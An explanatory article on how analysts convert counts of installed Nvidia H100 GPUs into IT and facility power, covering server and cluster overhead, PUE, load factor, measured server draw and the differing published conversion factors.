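# Facility power per installed Nvidia H100 and the 1.4 kW conversion factor

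## What the power of an installed H100 includes

The H100 is a GPU (graphics processing unit) that Nvidia makes for data centers. Engineers first developed GPUs to draw images, and the chips now do much of the arithmetic behind AI models. AI companies install H100s by the thousand, and analysts often want to convert a company's chip count into megawatts of electricity. Others want to estimate how many chips a site could hold from its megawatts.

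A common shortcut is to count about 1.4 kilowatts (kW) per installed H100, twice the 700 watts (W) at which Nvidia rates the chip alone. By this measure, a company with 100,000 H100s needs about 140 megawatts (MW) for its computing equipment. The whole site needs more than that at full load, because it also has to cool the equipment and loses some electricity before it reaches the equipment. *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024), an analysis for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, gives 1,389 W per H100, excluding cooling, although people often quote the number as if it covered the whole site. Published conversions differ largely because analysts include different things in the power of "an H100", and because some mean a maximum while others mean an average.

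### Chip, server, IT equipment, facility

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI data centers, uses four categories for a site's power: the GPUs, the servers that hold them, all IT equipment, and the total facility. Each category includes the one before it.

The narrowest boundary includes only the chip. Nvidia gives the SXM version of the H100, which the usual conversions assume, a maximum thermal design power (TDP) of up to 700 W. TDP is the maximum sustained power for which a manufacturer rates a chip. *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues, 2025) explains that chipmakers state a maximum heat output so that engineers can design a cooling system around it. Practically all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, so the heat rating also serves as an electrical rating. Nvidia lists the 700 W as configurable, so an operator can set a lower limit.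 Nvidia also sells a plug-in card version, the H100 NVL, at 350 to 400 W, and a chip count that includes these cards needs a lower starting figure.

An H100 needs other hardware to run, and that hardware also uses power. Nvidia's DGX H100 server holds eight H100s. According to its user guide, it also contains two Intel processors, 2 terabytes of memory, ten solid-state drives, switches that connect the GPUs to one another, and network cards. Fans and power supplies use electricity too. The whole server draws at most 10.2 kW, compared with 5.6 kW for the eight GPUs at their TDP. Other manufacturers build servers around Nvidia's HGX H100, a board with eight connected GPUs. They choose the remaining parts themselves, so their servers' total power can differ from the DGX's.

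Large training jobs run on many servers, which need a network, storage and some machines to manage them. Nvidia's (2023) design guide for the SuperPOD describes a reference cluster of 127 DGX servers with 1,016 GPUs. The cluster also has storage systems, a handful of management machines and 80 network switches, 48 of which carry traffic between the GPU servers. IT power is the power for all this equipment, including the GPU servers. SemiAnalysis calls the capacity to supply it "Critical IT Power", which Patel and colleagues define as the usable electrical capacity on the data center floor for equipment in the racks, excluding cooling and power delivery.

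The outermost boundary is the whole facility, and facility power is all the power the site draws from the grid or its own generators. *Datacenter Anatomy Part 1* (Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, 2024) describes the electricity's path to the servers. A large site typically receives it at more than 100,000 volts, and transformers lower it in two steps to 415 volts, which is common in American data centers. Switchgear distributes the electricity and cuts it off if there is a fault. It then passes through an uninterruptible power supply, a bank of batteries with its electronics, which supplies power for the minute or so that the backup generators need to start. Some of the electricity turns into heat before it reaches a server.

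As a rule of thumb, Ontiveros and colleagues attribute 60–80% of non-IT electricity to cooling, 15–30% to the electrical system, and 5–20% to lighting and other uses. In a typical air-cooled building, server fans blow hot air into the room, indoor units transfer the heat to water, and chillers, which work like very large refrigerators, cool the water and release the heat outdoors.

The line between IT equipment and facility is less clear than the physical layout suggests. The international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Data centres key performance indicators — Part 2* (2026), counts equipment as IT if it stores, processes or transports data. But its detailed list also counts fans and pumps inside the racks as IT, and it counts a server that only controls the building's chillers as part of the facility.

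### Capacity and average draw

Power is the rate at which equipment uses electricity, and energy is the amount it uses over time. Equipment that draws 140 MW uses 140 megawatt-hours (MWh) in one hour and, at that rate, would use about 1.23 million MWh in a year of 8,760 hours.

In practice it would use less, since no large site runs at full power all year. Every boundary has two power figures. Capacity is the most that the equipment inside can draw at one time. Average draw is the energy it uses over a period divided by the number of hours. Ontiveros and colleagues note that an American home can draw up to 10 kW at a given moment but averages about 1.2 kW. Data centers run much closer to capacity. The same analysts put average use at 50–60% of capacity for ordinary cloud computing and above 80% for AI training. Epoch AI, which covered 96 AI data centers with a combined facility capacity of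 19.6 gigawatts in November 2026, gives a typical range of 60–80% and attributes the shortfall to idle time and maintenance.

Engineers size a grid connection by capacity because the lines and transformers have to carry the highest load. American rules also go by capacity. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees interstate electricity transmission, and its *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) contains a proposed definition of a "large load" that includes a peak of 50 MW or more. Under AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff*, in force since July 2025, anyone connecting a new data center of 25 MW or more has to apply for a stated capacity and pay a study fee that rises with that capacity. Companies that rent out data center space also charge by capacity, but they count only IT power and price the lease per kilowatt.

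An electricity bill depends mainly on energy use, and so on average draw. Large customers may also pay a demand charge based on their peak draw or the capacity they have reserved. AEP Ohio bills a data center with a 100 MW contract for at least 82.5 MW of demand each month, however little it uses, so a half-idle site would save much less than half of its bill.

The combined ratings of installed equipment can overstate a site's capacity because operators buy spares. Ontiveros and colleagues describe a campus with a peak of 150 MW that could run on two transformers of 80 megavolt-amperes each (a megavolt-ampere is roughly equal to a megawatt). Its owner might install a third in case one failed, but this would not increase the campus's capacity. Similarly, the six power supplies in a DGX H100 server have a combined rating of 19.8 kW, almost twice what the server can draw.

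### PUE, peak PUE and load factor

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the usual measure of how much energy a facility uses beyond what its IT equipment uses. ISO/IEC defines it as the total energy a data center consumes over twelve continuous months, divided by the energy its IT equipment consumes over the same months. At a PUE of 1.5, half a kilowatt-hour goes to cooling, losses and lighting for every kilowatt-hour the IT equipment uses.

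PUE compares yearly totals, so it averages over cold nights and hot afternoons. Planners sizing a power connection need the ratio under the most demanding conditions. Epoch AI's *Methodology* calls this peak PUE and defines it as facility power capacity divided by IT power capacity. Epoch AI expects it to be slightly higher than ordinary PUE because hot summer days demand more cooling. The ISO/IEC standard's "designed PUE" forecasts the ordinary ratio from a building's design targets, so it does not replace peak PUE.

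Load factor is the average IT power a site draws as a share of its IT power capacity. Patel and colleagues call it the utilization rate. They also distinguish power use from MFU (model FLOPs utilization), which is the share of a chip's theoretical arithmetic speed that a program achieves. A chip can draw close to its full power while its MFU is well under 50%, so a published MFU cannot be used as a load factor.

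A hypothetical site shows how the three quantities are related. It has 10 MW of IT capacity, and its grid connection and cooling can support 13 MW in total. Over one year, its IT equipment uses 61,320 MWh and the whole site uses 73,584 MWh. Dividing by 8,760 hours gives an average of 7 MW for the IT equipment and 8.4 MW for the whole site.

| | Capacity | Average over the year |
|---|---|---|
| IT equipment | 10 MW | 7 MW |
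| Whole facility | 13 MW | 8.4 MW |
| Facility ÷ IT | 1.3 (peak PUE) | 1.2 (PUE) |

The load factor is 7 ÷ 10, or 0.7. Multiplying the facility's 13 MW by this factor gives an average of 9.1 MW, which is about 8% too high because the calculation applies the hottest day's cooling needs to the entire year.

PUE can also rise when a site's total power falls, which affects conversions. Suppose the same site replaced its server fans with liquid cooling, cutting its average IT power from 7 to 6.5 MW, while its other consumption stayed at 1.4 MW. The total would fall from 8.4 to 7.9 MW, but the PUE would rise from 1.20 to about 1.22. Ontiveros and colleagues point out this effect, and ISO/IEC rules out using PUE to compare data centers because climate, spare equipment and the use of the IT equipment all influence it. An estimate of H100 power should therefore use the PUE of a building whose servers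 have the same type of cooling as those in the IT figure. The 10.2 kW figure for an air-cooled DGX already includes its fans.

### The general formula

The conversion from chips to a site's capacity moves outward through the four boundaries, with one ratio for each step:

Facility capacity = number of chips × TDP × server overhead × cluster overhead × peak PUE

Server overhead is the power of a server divided by the combined TDP of its GPUs. Cluster overhead is the power of all IT equipment divided by the power of the servers alone. Multiplying the combined TDP of all the GPUs by these two ratios and the PUE gives the power of the facility. Epoch AI multiplies the same three ratios in its breakdown of AI data centers, using values for a site at peak operation. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which describes the method for an older dataset on GPU clusters, uses a single "system overhead" in place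 of server and cluster overhead.

Without its last factor, the formula gives IT capacity, which is also the starting point for average draw:

Average facility draw = IT capacity × load factor × PUE

The ordinary, yearly PUE applies here. Multiplying the result by 8,760 hours gives the site's annual energy use in MWh.

An analyst can start the calculation at any boundary, as long as they leave out the factors already included in the starting figure. A calculation that starts from the 10.2 kW of a DGX server needs no server overhead. One that starts from SemiAnalysis's 1,389 W needs neither overhead factor, but it still needs a PUE, and treating 1,389 W as an all-in figure understates the site's power.

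The same confusion leads to an overestimate when converting in the other direction, from megawatts to chips. A sample record in Epoch AI's database, for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, lists 206 MW of IT power and 288 MW of facility power. Both figures describe the same buildings on the same date, and a news report could fairly use either. Anyone who mistook the 288 MW for IT power would overestimate the number of chips the site could run by 40%.

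## Adding up the computing equipment, from 700 W to about 1.4 kW

Patel and colleagues calculate 1,389 W per H100 by dividing the power of a complete DGX server among its eight GPUs, then adding each GPU's share of the power for the cluster's network, storage and management equipment.

### The server

A DGX H100 draws up to 10,200 W, or 1,275 W for each of its eight GPUs. Each GPU uses 700 W of this at its TDP. Patel and colleagues attribute the remaining 575 W or so to the GPU's share of the server's processors, memory, internal switches and network cards, and of the transceivers, which convert electrical signals into light for fiber-optic cables. The server overhead is 1,275 ÷ 700, or about 1.82.

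The 575 W per GPU comes from subtracting the GPUs' 5,600 W from the server's 10,200 W and dividing by eight. It therefore also includes the server's fans and power-supply losses, which Patel and colleagues do not list by name.

### The cluster

Readers can check the second step against Nvidia's SuperPOD design guide, which lists the expected average and peak power for each type of equipment in the 127-server cluster. The averages add up as follows.

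| Equipment | Units | Expected average power | Per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGX H100 servers | 127 | 1,295,400 W | 1,275 W |
| Switches between GPU servers | 48 | 66,048 W | 65 W |
| Storage switches | 16 | 22,016 W | 22 W |
| Storage | varies | 17,280 W | 17 W |
| Management machines | 9 | 5,920 W | 6 W |
| Management switches | 16 | 4,512 W | 4 W |
| Total | | 1,411,176 W | 1,389 W |

The total is 11,112 W per server, or 1,389 W per GPU. Both match the figures from Patel and colleagues to the watt, so their figure is in effect Nvidia's own estimate for one cluster design. Cluster overhead is 11,112 ÷ 10,200, or about 1.09. Together, the two overheads multiply the chip's TDP by 1.98.

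More than half of the 114 W that the cluster adds per GPU goes to the switches between GPU servers. The power used by storage is less certain, because the amount of storage varies between customers and Nvidia shows only a typical example. But doubling the storage would raise the total by little more than 1%.

Epoch AI's analysis of how far AI training can grow by 2030 starts from the same table but rounds the total to 1.4 MW. Dividing this by 1,016 GPUs gives 1,378 W each, about 1.97 times the TDP. Because of the rounding, this is 11 W less than the 1,389 W figure.

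A later SemiAnalysis article has a larger discrepancy. In *100,000 H100 Clusters*, Patel and Nishball (2024) count 700 W for the GPU, about 575 W for the rest of the server, and roughly 10% more for everything else. This adds up to about 1,400 W per GPU, or 140 MW for 100,000 GPUs, yet they put the cluster's IT power at about 150 MW. Some of the difference could be real, since a very large cluster needs more layers of switches than a SuperPOD. But to reach 1,500 W per GPU, the equipment outside the servers would have to draw about 225 W per GPU, nearly twice as much as in the SuperPOD and well above the 10% that Patel and Nishball allow.

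Other analysts have nevertheless adopted the higher number. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) produced with Epoch AI, cites Patel and Nishball for a figure of about 1,500 W per H100 in larger clusters. EPRI adds that this is consistent with xAI's Memphis data center, which draws 150 MW for 100,000 H100s. However, EPRI defines power demand as the peak for a whole data center, including cooling. If the Memphis figure follows that definition, the computing equipment there needs less than 1,500 W per GPU, and the two figures match only by coincidence.

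### Is 10.2 kW a maximum or an average?

Patel and colleagues call 10,200 W the "expected average power" of a DGX server in normal operation, but Nvidia treats it as a maximum. The SuperPOD guide and the server's user guide both list "10.2 kW max", and Nvidia sizes circuits on the same basis. In Nvidia's *Electrical Specifications* for the SuperPOD, each rack of servers has three power circuits, any two of which must be able to carry the whole load if the third fails. Each circuit must therefore support half of the rack's peak, which Nvidia gives as 20.4 kW for a rack of four servers. This equals two servers at 10.2 kW each. The type of circuit that Nvidia prefers can carry 21.8 kW, which would leave little room if the servers averaged 10.2 kW and peaked higher.

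The term "expected average power" comes from Nvidia's SuperPOD table, which lists 10,200 W as both the average and the peak for a server. According to a footnote, DGX H100 systems run at or near their peak continuously on AI work. Nvidia does not assume this for the other equipment. A switch between GPU servers, for example, has an expected average of 1,376 W and an expected peak of 1,720 W. The server's "average" is therefore its maximum rating, assuming constant use.

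As a result, the 1,389 W figure combines the servers' maximum power with the other equipment's average power. If all the equipment ran at its expected peak, the SuperPOD would need 1,442,120 W, or 1,419 W per GPU. That is only about 2% higher, so 1,389 W still works as an estimate of capacity.

In the user guide, Nvidia lists a heat output of 38,557 British thermal units per hour, or 11.3 kW, which is more than a server with a maximum draw of 10.2 kW could sustain. The figure in the SuperPOD guide is 34,804 units per hour, which does correspond to 10.2 kW.

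Whether the rating is a maximum or an average matters when an analyst applies a load factor. If the rating is a maximum, the load factor accounts for both idle hours and the gap between rated power and what servers draw while working. If 10.2 kW were already the average draw of a working server, a load factor that included that gap would count it twice and make the result too low.

Patel and colleagues' example only makes sense if 1,389 W per GPU is a maximum. They multiply it by 20,480 GPUs to get 28.4 MW, which they describe as the capacity a company would have to build or buy. They then take 80% of that as the average draw, partly because IT equipment does not usually run at its full design capability.

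### Measured power of H100 servers

H100 servers metered during training drew well under 10.2 kW. Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, tested one air-cooled HGX server with eight H100s at Brookhaven National Laboratory. They measured the server's total power at the power distribution units in its rack, so the readings included its fans.

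They trained an image classifier twice, processing 512 images at a time in one run and 4,096 in the other. They also spent eight hours fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter model to answer questions about pictures. To find the server's maximum power draw, they ran a program that keeps the GPUs calculating constantly, first alone and then with a similar program for the CPUs.

| Workload | Median server power | Average GPU utilization |
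|---|---|---|
| Idle | 1.86 kW | not applicable |
| Image classifier, 512 at a time | 4.68 kW | 36% |
| Image classifier, 4,096 at a time | 6.26 kW | 77% |
| Language model fine-tuning | 7.92 kW | 93% |
| GPU stress test | 7.97 kW | 100% |
| GPU and processor stress test | 8.43 kW | 100% |

The highest reading was 8.48 kW, or 1,060 W per GPU, which is 17% below 10.2 kW. The language model's maximum was 8.42 kW, so a demanding real job can use nearly all the power this server can draw.

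The comparison with 10.2 kW is only approximate. Latif and colleagues call that figure the manufacturer's rating, but it is the rating of Nvidia's DGX, which has Intel processors and 2 terabytes of memory. Their server had AMD processors and 1.5 terabytes of memory, and these differences may account for part of the 17%. The server also trained alone, so its network cards carried little traffic.

*Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy Estimation* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) combines the Brookhaven readings with data that a cloud company, Sustainable Metal Cloud (SMC), submitted to MLPerf, an industry benchmark for AI training. SMC's jobs ran on 1, 8 or 64 servers with eight H100s each. Servers averaged 7.67 kW each when 64 of them trained a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters. Another 64-server job produced the highest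 single reading in the combined data, 8.76 kW. The highest average for any job was 7.79 kW, about 76% of the DGX rating of 10.2 kW, from the Brookhaven language model on its single server. Networked training raised the peaks slightly but did not bring the servers near the DGX rating.

These lower figures greatly affect energy estimates. When Newkirk and colleagues predicted the power of training jobs from manufacturers' ratings, they were off by 27–37% on average. A model that used the amount of computation per server, with separate values for language models and image classifiers, was off by 11.4%.

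SMC itself reports a much higher average for air-cooled HGX H100 servers, 9.50 kW in its own tests, and suggests a range of 9 to 11.5 kW. SMC benefits from a high figure because it promotes its own servers as an alternative to air-cooled ones, and the figure appears in a calculator that compares the two. But if SMC's servers do use less power than air-cooled ones, its benchmark data may make the averages in Newkirk and colleagues' study too low for an air-cooled site.

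The Brookhaven measurements are better evidence about air cooling because Latif and colleagues describe how they made them. But the measurements cover one server in a room at about 24 °C, and Nvidia allows a DGX to run at up to 30 °C. Fans have to spin faster in warmer air, so the same server could draw more power in a warmer room.

### HGX servers, liquid cooling and copper cables

Patel and colleagues consider the DGX somewhat overprovisioned, with more storage and other equipment than a typical HGX server, and they adjust for this in their wider estimates of the industry's power needs. The 1,389 W figure is for the DGX without this adjustment. No single HGX value can replace it, because HGX servers differ between manufacturers. A company that knows which servers it has should start from that model's power rating.

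Liquid cooling can make a bigger difference, because it reduces the need for server fans. Patel and colleagues estimated that removing fan power could cut a rack's consumption by about 10%. *Cooling Matters* (Latif, Shafique and colleagues, 2025) compared two servers with eight H100s each. One was air-cooled and had eight fans. The other ran coolant through metal plates on its GPUs and processors, and needed only four fans for the remaining parts. In a two-hour stress test, the air-cooled server averaged 8.16 kW and the liquid-cooled one 6.99 kW, which is 14% less. The liquid-cooled GPUs also completed about 17% more calculations per second, probably because cooler chips can run at higher clock speeds.

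The gap was similar when the team fine-tuned five language models. The air-cooled server averaged 6.1–6.6 kW, depending on the model, and the liquid-cooled server averaged 5.0–5.3 kW. On average, the liquid-cooled server used about 1.2 kW less, or roughly 150 W per GPU. Only about 20 W of that came from the GPUs. Latif and colleagues attribute the savings mainly to the fans, which speed up as the chips get hotter. The two servers differed by only 85 W in one lighter job, training a small video model.

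The experiment cannot show exactly how much the fans contributed, because the air-cooled server had 64-core processors, the liquid-cooled one had 48-core processors, and the team did not meter individual parts. The reduction applies to IT power, not to the whole site, because some of the cooling work moves from the server's fans to the facility's pumps and chilled water.

Copper network cables offer a smaller saving. Patel and Nishball report that a switch for InfiniBand, the network that links GPU servers in a SuperPOD, uses 747 W with copper cables and up to 1,500 W with optical transceivers. Copper works only over less than about 3 meters, so some operators put switches in the same racks as the servers. If all 64 InfiniBand switches in a SuperPOD used 747 W instead of Nvidia's expected average of 1,376 W, the cluster would save about 40 W per GPU. A real cluster would save less because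 its longer connections still need fiber.

### Rated and measured power in a conversion

Using measured power instead of the DGX rating lowers the total by a fifth, from 1,389 W to about 1,100 W of IT power per GPU during demanding training. The Brookhaven server drew 7.92 kW while fine-tuning its language model, or 990 W per GPU, and the SuperPOD's network, storage and management equipment adds 114 W. The 1,100 W figure already reflects the gap between rated and actual power, so an analyst using it to estimate a yearly average should reduce it only for the time when the servers are idle or doing lighter work.

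Most operators still plan capacity using the rated power because, as Latif and colleagues explain, a shortage of power is more costly than a surplus. Each rack at Brookhaven receives 70 kW and holds five HGX servers. At the rated 10.2 kW each, the servers need 51 kW, which leaves 27% of the rack's power in reserve. Six servers at the measured maximum of 8.48 kW would also need about 51 kW, so the laboratory could add a sixth server to each rack and keep the same reserve.

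## Adding cooling and power losses, and choosing peak or average

Patel and colleagues use their figure of 1,389 W per H100 to calculate the annual electricity bill for an example cluster of 20,480 GPUs. They assume a load factor of 0.80, a PUE of 1.25 and an average American electricity price of 8.3 cents per kilowatt-hour.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IT capacity | 20,480 × 1,389 W | 28.4 MW |
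| Average IT draw | × 0.80 | 22.8 MW |
| Average facility draw | × 1.25 | 28.4 MW |
| Annual energy | × 8,760 hours | about 249,000 MWh |
| Annual cost | × $83 per MWh | $20.7 million |

IT capacity and average facility draw are both 28.4 MW because 0.80 × 1.25 = 1. On average, the IT equipment draws 5.7 MW less than its capacity, and cooling and electrical losses add 5.7 MW. About 1.4 kW per GPU is therefore both the IT capacity and the average draw of the whole site, but only with these two assumptions. This coincidence may be one reason people quote 1.4 kW as an all-in figure.

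With all the IT equipment at full load, the site's draw rises to a maximum of 1,389 × 1.25 = 1,736 W per GPU, or 35.6 MW in total. A developer who applied for a 28.4 MW grid connection would be about 7 MW short.

Other assumptions give quite different results, shown here in watts of facility power per GPU:

| Load factor | PUE 1.1 | PUE 1.25 | PUE 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 917 | 1,042 | 1,167 |
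| 0.8 | 1,222 | 1,389 | 1,556 |
| 1.0 | 1,528 | 1,736 | 1,945 |

The highest value is more than twice the lowest, although every cell starts from the same 1,389 W. Load factor matters more than PUE over these ranges. Raising the load factor from 0.6 to 1.0 increases the result by 67%, while raising the PUE from 1.1 to 1.4 increases it by 27%. The bottom row gives the capacity the site needs if the PUE is a peak value, and the other two rows give yearly average power if the PUE is the usual annual average.

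### Evidence for PUE

Published PUEs for large sites run from about 1.1 to 1.45, depending mainly on who built the site and how they cool it. The last column below shows facility power per H100 at each PUE, using SemiAnalysis's load factor of 0.80.

| Sites | PUE | Basis | Average facility draw per H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's data centers, 2025 | 1.09 | Company average | 1,211 W |
| Specialized AI sites, 2023 | 1.14 | Simulation | 1,267 W |
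| SemiAnalysis's 20,480-GPU example | 1.25 | Assumption | 1,389 W |
| Typical colocation site | 1.35 | Assumption | 1,500 W |
| Sites of 30 MW or more | 1.44 | Industry average | 1,600 W |

Epoch AI cites the figures for Google, colocation and sites of 30 MW or more. The last figure, 1.44, comes from the Uptime Institute, which surveys data center operators. Ontiveros and colleagues criticize Uptime's overall average, about 1.6, because the survey largely leaves out the biggest cloud companies and weights every respondent equally. The 1.44 figure may have the same weaknesses. Ontiveros and colleagues put Google and Meta at around 1.1, and Microsoft and Amazon at around 1.15.

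The PUE of 1.14 comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL) via Epoch AI, which contrasts it with a national average of 1.43. LBNL's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2025) simulated different types of building and cooling system using weather data from 965 American stations. It tried 50 sets of operating conditions for each combination and adjusted the results to fit PUEs that the industry reported.

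These simulations assume that all equipment works as designed, which LBNL acknowledges is rarely the case. In some data centers, for example, one air conditioner humidifies the room while another dries it. LBNL's AI category also includes liquid-cooled sites, so 1.14 is probably too low for a building full of air-cooled DGX servers. LBNL's later *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) gives 1.145 for 2024 and 1.136 for 2030, but it uses the same method, so it is not independent support.

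SemiAnalysis's factor of 1.25 is reasonable for a new AI site, since Patel and colleagues report that most specifications for such sites set a target below 1.3. For H100s in rented space, 1.35 is a safer choice. For a large cloud company's own buildings, 1.1 to 1.15 may be enough.

### Peak PUE and server fans

Peak PUE is higher than the yearly average mainly because chillers use the most power in hot weather. Ontiveros and colleagues describe a large air-cooled chiller that uses 500 kW to remove 2 MW of heat when the outside air is at 35 °C. This adds about 0.25 W for every watt of IT power, before counting pumps, indoor fans and electrical losses. When the outside air is cold enough, the chiller can switch off its compressor, the part that uses the most electricity.

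Even at sites that normally run without chillers, PUE can rise above its average on hot days. Meta cools its older buildings with outside air, and its average PUE is 1.08. In some climates it adds air conditioners for the warmest summer days, when Ontiveros and colleagues expect the PUE to be much higher.

Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.4 for most sites outside the largest cloud companies. At that PUE, the site in SemiAnalysis's example would need a grid connection of 39.8 MW, though its average draw could still be 28.4 MW.

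PUE counts server fans as IT equipment, so air-cooled sites have a lower PUE than they would if fans counted as cooling. Patel and colleagues call PUE "a very flawed metric" for this reason. Fans use roughly 10% of a rack's power, and counting that as cooling would raise a PUE of 1.25 to 1.39 without changing the site's electricity use.

The effect grows in warm rooms. Many operators now supply their servers with warmer air, which saves energy on chillers and lowers the PUE. But the server fans may then have to spin faster. Fan power rises with the cube of speed, so a fan running 10% faster uses 33% more electricity. The extra fan power counts as IT power, so it lowers the PUE further even though it increases electricity use. The warmer room usually still saves energy overall, but less than the drop in PUE suggests.

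### Evidence for load factor

Load factor is less certain than PUE because few operators publish their actual power use. The 0.80 in SemiAnalysis's example is an assumption, and measurements suggest it is high for a yearly average. The highest job average in the data from Newkirk and colleagues was only 76% of the DGX rating. Adding 114 W per GPU for the rest of the cluster gives 1,088 W, or 78% of 1,389 W. To average a load factor of 0.80 over a year, a cluster of these servers would have to run a demanding training job without a break.

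LBNL allows for idle time by assuming that AI servers draw 70% of their rated power when working and 20% when idle, and that training servers work 80% of the time. The average is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60% of rated power, or 765 W per GPU for a DGX H100. If the network, storage and management equipment keeps drawing its usual 114 W per GPU, the total is 879 W, a load factor of about 0.63. At a PUE of 1.25, the facility would average 1.1 kW per GPU, about a fifth less than in SemiAnalysis's example.

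The evidence behind these inputs is uneven. LBNL based the 70% and the 20% on metered H100 servers, lowering the 70% from a measured 74% because some jobs do not keep the GPUs fully busy. The 80% working time came from conversations with industry experts, and Smith and colleagues write that there was almost no measured data to check it against.

Sites that mainly run finished models for users, known as inference, probably have lower load factors. Their operators install enough servers for the busiest hours, so many are lightly used the rest of the time. LBNL first assumed that inference servers work 40% of the time. After hearing from more experts, Smith and colleagues cut this to 20% by 2030. With the other assumptions unchanged, an inference server would average 30% of its rated power.

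That result depends heavily on idle power. Some operators keep idle servers more active so that they can respond faster. Experts suggested to Smith and colleagues that idle power at such sites could reach 50% of the rating, which would raise the average to 54%. However, a hardware architect at a chipmaker confirmed the original 20% for idle power.

Smith and colleagues give a figure of 80% for training, but it measures computing activity and corresponds to about 60% of rated power. Using 80% as the load factor would overestimate the site's average power draw by about a quarter.

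The result from LBNL's assumptions for training is near the bottom of Epoch AI's 60–80% range for average consumption, and SemiAnalysis's 0.80 is at the top. Epoch AI gives the range right after a total for facility capacity, so it probably means a share of facility power, including cooling at its peak. For an H100 site with a peak PUE of 1.4, the range would be 60–80% of 1,945 W, or about 1,170 to 1,560 W.

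Some published percentages look like load factors but have a different denominator. *Beyond the Headlines* (Bertolacini, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026), a study by the consultancy E3, gives 80–90% for data centers. CloudHQ, a data center developer, paid for the study and reviewed it before publication. E3 divides average demand by the highest demand the site reached, which may be well below its capacity. A site with 13 MW of facility capacity and an average draw of 8.4 MW is using 65% of its capacity. If its highest draw was 10 MW, its load factor by E3's definition would be 84%.

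Smith and colleagues use a lower figure of about 50% for the average share of grid connection capacity that data centers draw. They caution that this figure is not well documented. Companies request more grid capacity than their equipment needs, so the percentage is lower than it would be if measured against IT capacity. Multiplying 1,389 W by 0.5 would underestimate an H100's average draw, and using E3's 0.9 would probably overestimate it.

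### A cross-check from training estimates

A later SemiAnalysis estimate implies about 1.8 kW of facility power per H100 during training. In *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, Patel and Nishball (2025) studied a cluster of 128 H100s training GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. With December 2024 software and the 16-bit number format BF16, the cluster reached an MFU of 54% and used an estimated 3.63 joules per token (a word or part of a word).

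The conversion from joules to watts that follows is not SemiAnalysis's own:

- An H100 can perform about 989 trillion BF16 operations per second, and 54% of this is 534 trillion.
- Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or 1.05 trillion for GPT-3.
- Each GPU therefore processes 534 ÷ 1.05 ≈ 509 tokens per second.
- At 3.63 joules per token, this comes to about 1,850 joules per second, or 1.85 kW.

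The six-operation rule leaves out some of the operations that relate tokens to one another, which add about 3% to the total for this model. Including them lowers the result to about 1.8 kW. Patel and Nishball's costs for the 8-bit format FP8 give the same result. At $1.42 per GPU-hour and 54.2 cents per million tokens, each GPU processes about 728 tokens per second. Their figure for FP8 is 2.46 joules per token, or 1.79 kW per GPU at that speed.

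Dividing 1.79–1.85 kW by the colocation PUE of 1.35 gives 1,330–1,370 W of IT power, within 5% of the 1,389 W figure. Patel and Nishball estimated the cluster's total IT power and multiplied it by the PUE of a typical colocation site, rather than metering the electricity. The close match therefore shows that SemiAnalysis's two estimates are consistent, and that the later one assumes IT equipment running near its full capacity. It does not show that real clusters draw this much power.

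Metered servers used less power. Newkirk and colleagues report 7.67 kW per server for GPT-3 training, or 959 W per GPU, including a share of the network's power. Adding the SuperPOD's full 114 W, which counts some of the network twice, and applying the same PUE of 1.35 gives about 1.45 kW per GPU. That is still roughly a fifth below the modeled figure, though SMC's servers may also use less power than ordinary air-cooled ones.

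## How SemiAnalysis, Aschenbrenner and Epoch AI convert H100 counts into megawatts

Published methods for converting H100 counts into power give between 100 and 203 MW for 100,000 chips. SemiAnalysis has used several conversion factors since 2024, most recently 1.37 kW per chip on its specifications page *NVIDIA H100 SXM*. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, uses two factors in *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). Epoch AI uses different factors for different datasets.

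| Method | Per H100 | 100,000 H100s | Boundary | Peak or average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, March 2024 | 1,389 W | 139 MW | IT equipment | Peak |
| SemiAnalysis, June 2024 | 1,500 W | 150 MW | IT equipment | Peak |
| SemiAnalysis, current page | 1,370 W | 137 MW | Facility, by its own description | Peak |
| Aschenbrenner, citing SemiAnalysis | 1,400 W | 140 MW | Facility, by his description | Not stated |
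| Aschenbrenner, forecast table | 1,000 W | 100 MW | Facility | Constant use, so both |
| Epoch AI, GPU clusters dataset | 1,452 W | 145 MW | Facility | Peak, but with a yearly PUE |
| Epoch AI, August 2024 | 1,700 W | 170 MW | Facility | Peak |
| Epoch AI, all chips sold | 1,750 W | 175 MW | Facility | Peak |
| Epoch AI, data centers of the largest cloud companies | 1,744 W | 174 MW | Facility | Peak |
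| Epoch AI, other data centers | 2,035 W | 203 MW | Facility | Peak |

Cooling and electrical losses explain most of the spread. SemiAnalysis leaves them out of its 139 MW figure, while Epoch AI assumes that they add 40% at peak and arrives at 203 MW. Without them, Epoch AI's method gives 145 MW of IT power, 6 MW more than SemiAnalysis's figure.

### SemiAnalysis: from IT power to "all-in" power

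SemiAnalysis's two figures from 2024 both describe Critical IT Power. Its later benchmark of how efficiently chips run finished models uses facility power instead. In *InferenceMAX™*, Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025) divide each system's output by its "all-in provisioned utility" megawatts. They add up the TDP of every component in the cluster, then include distribution losses and the power for chillers and cooling towers. This total is a capacity, and they expect actual draw to be lower when chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. In *Tokens per megawatt*, SemiAnalysis also describes its power figure as a capacity model, not measured power.

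The benchmark's current figure is 1.37 kW per H100. SemiAnalysis says this includes the server's processors, its network cards and a share of the cooling. According to its *Power usage effectiveness*, the all-in figures are also based on the PUE of a modern AI data center, and the best large sites are approaching a PUE of 1.1.

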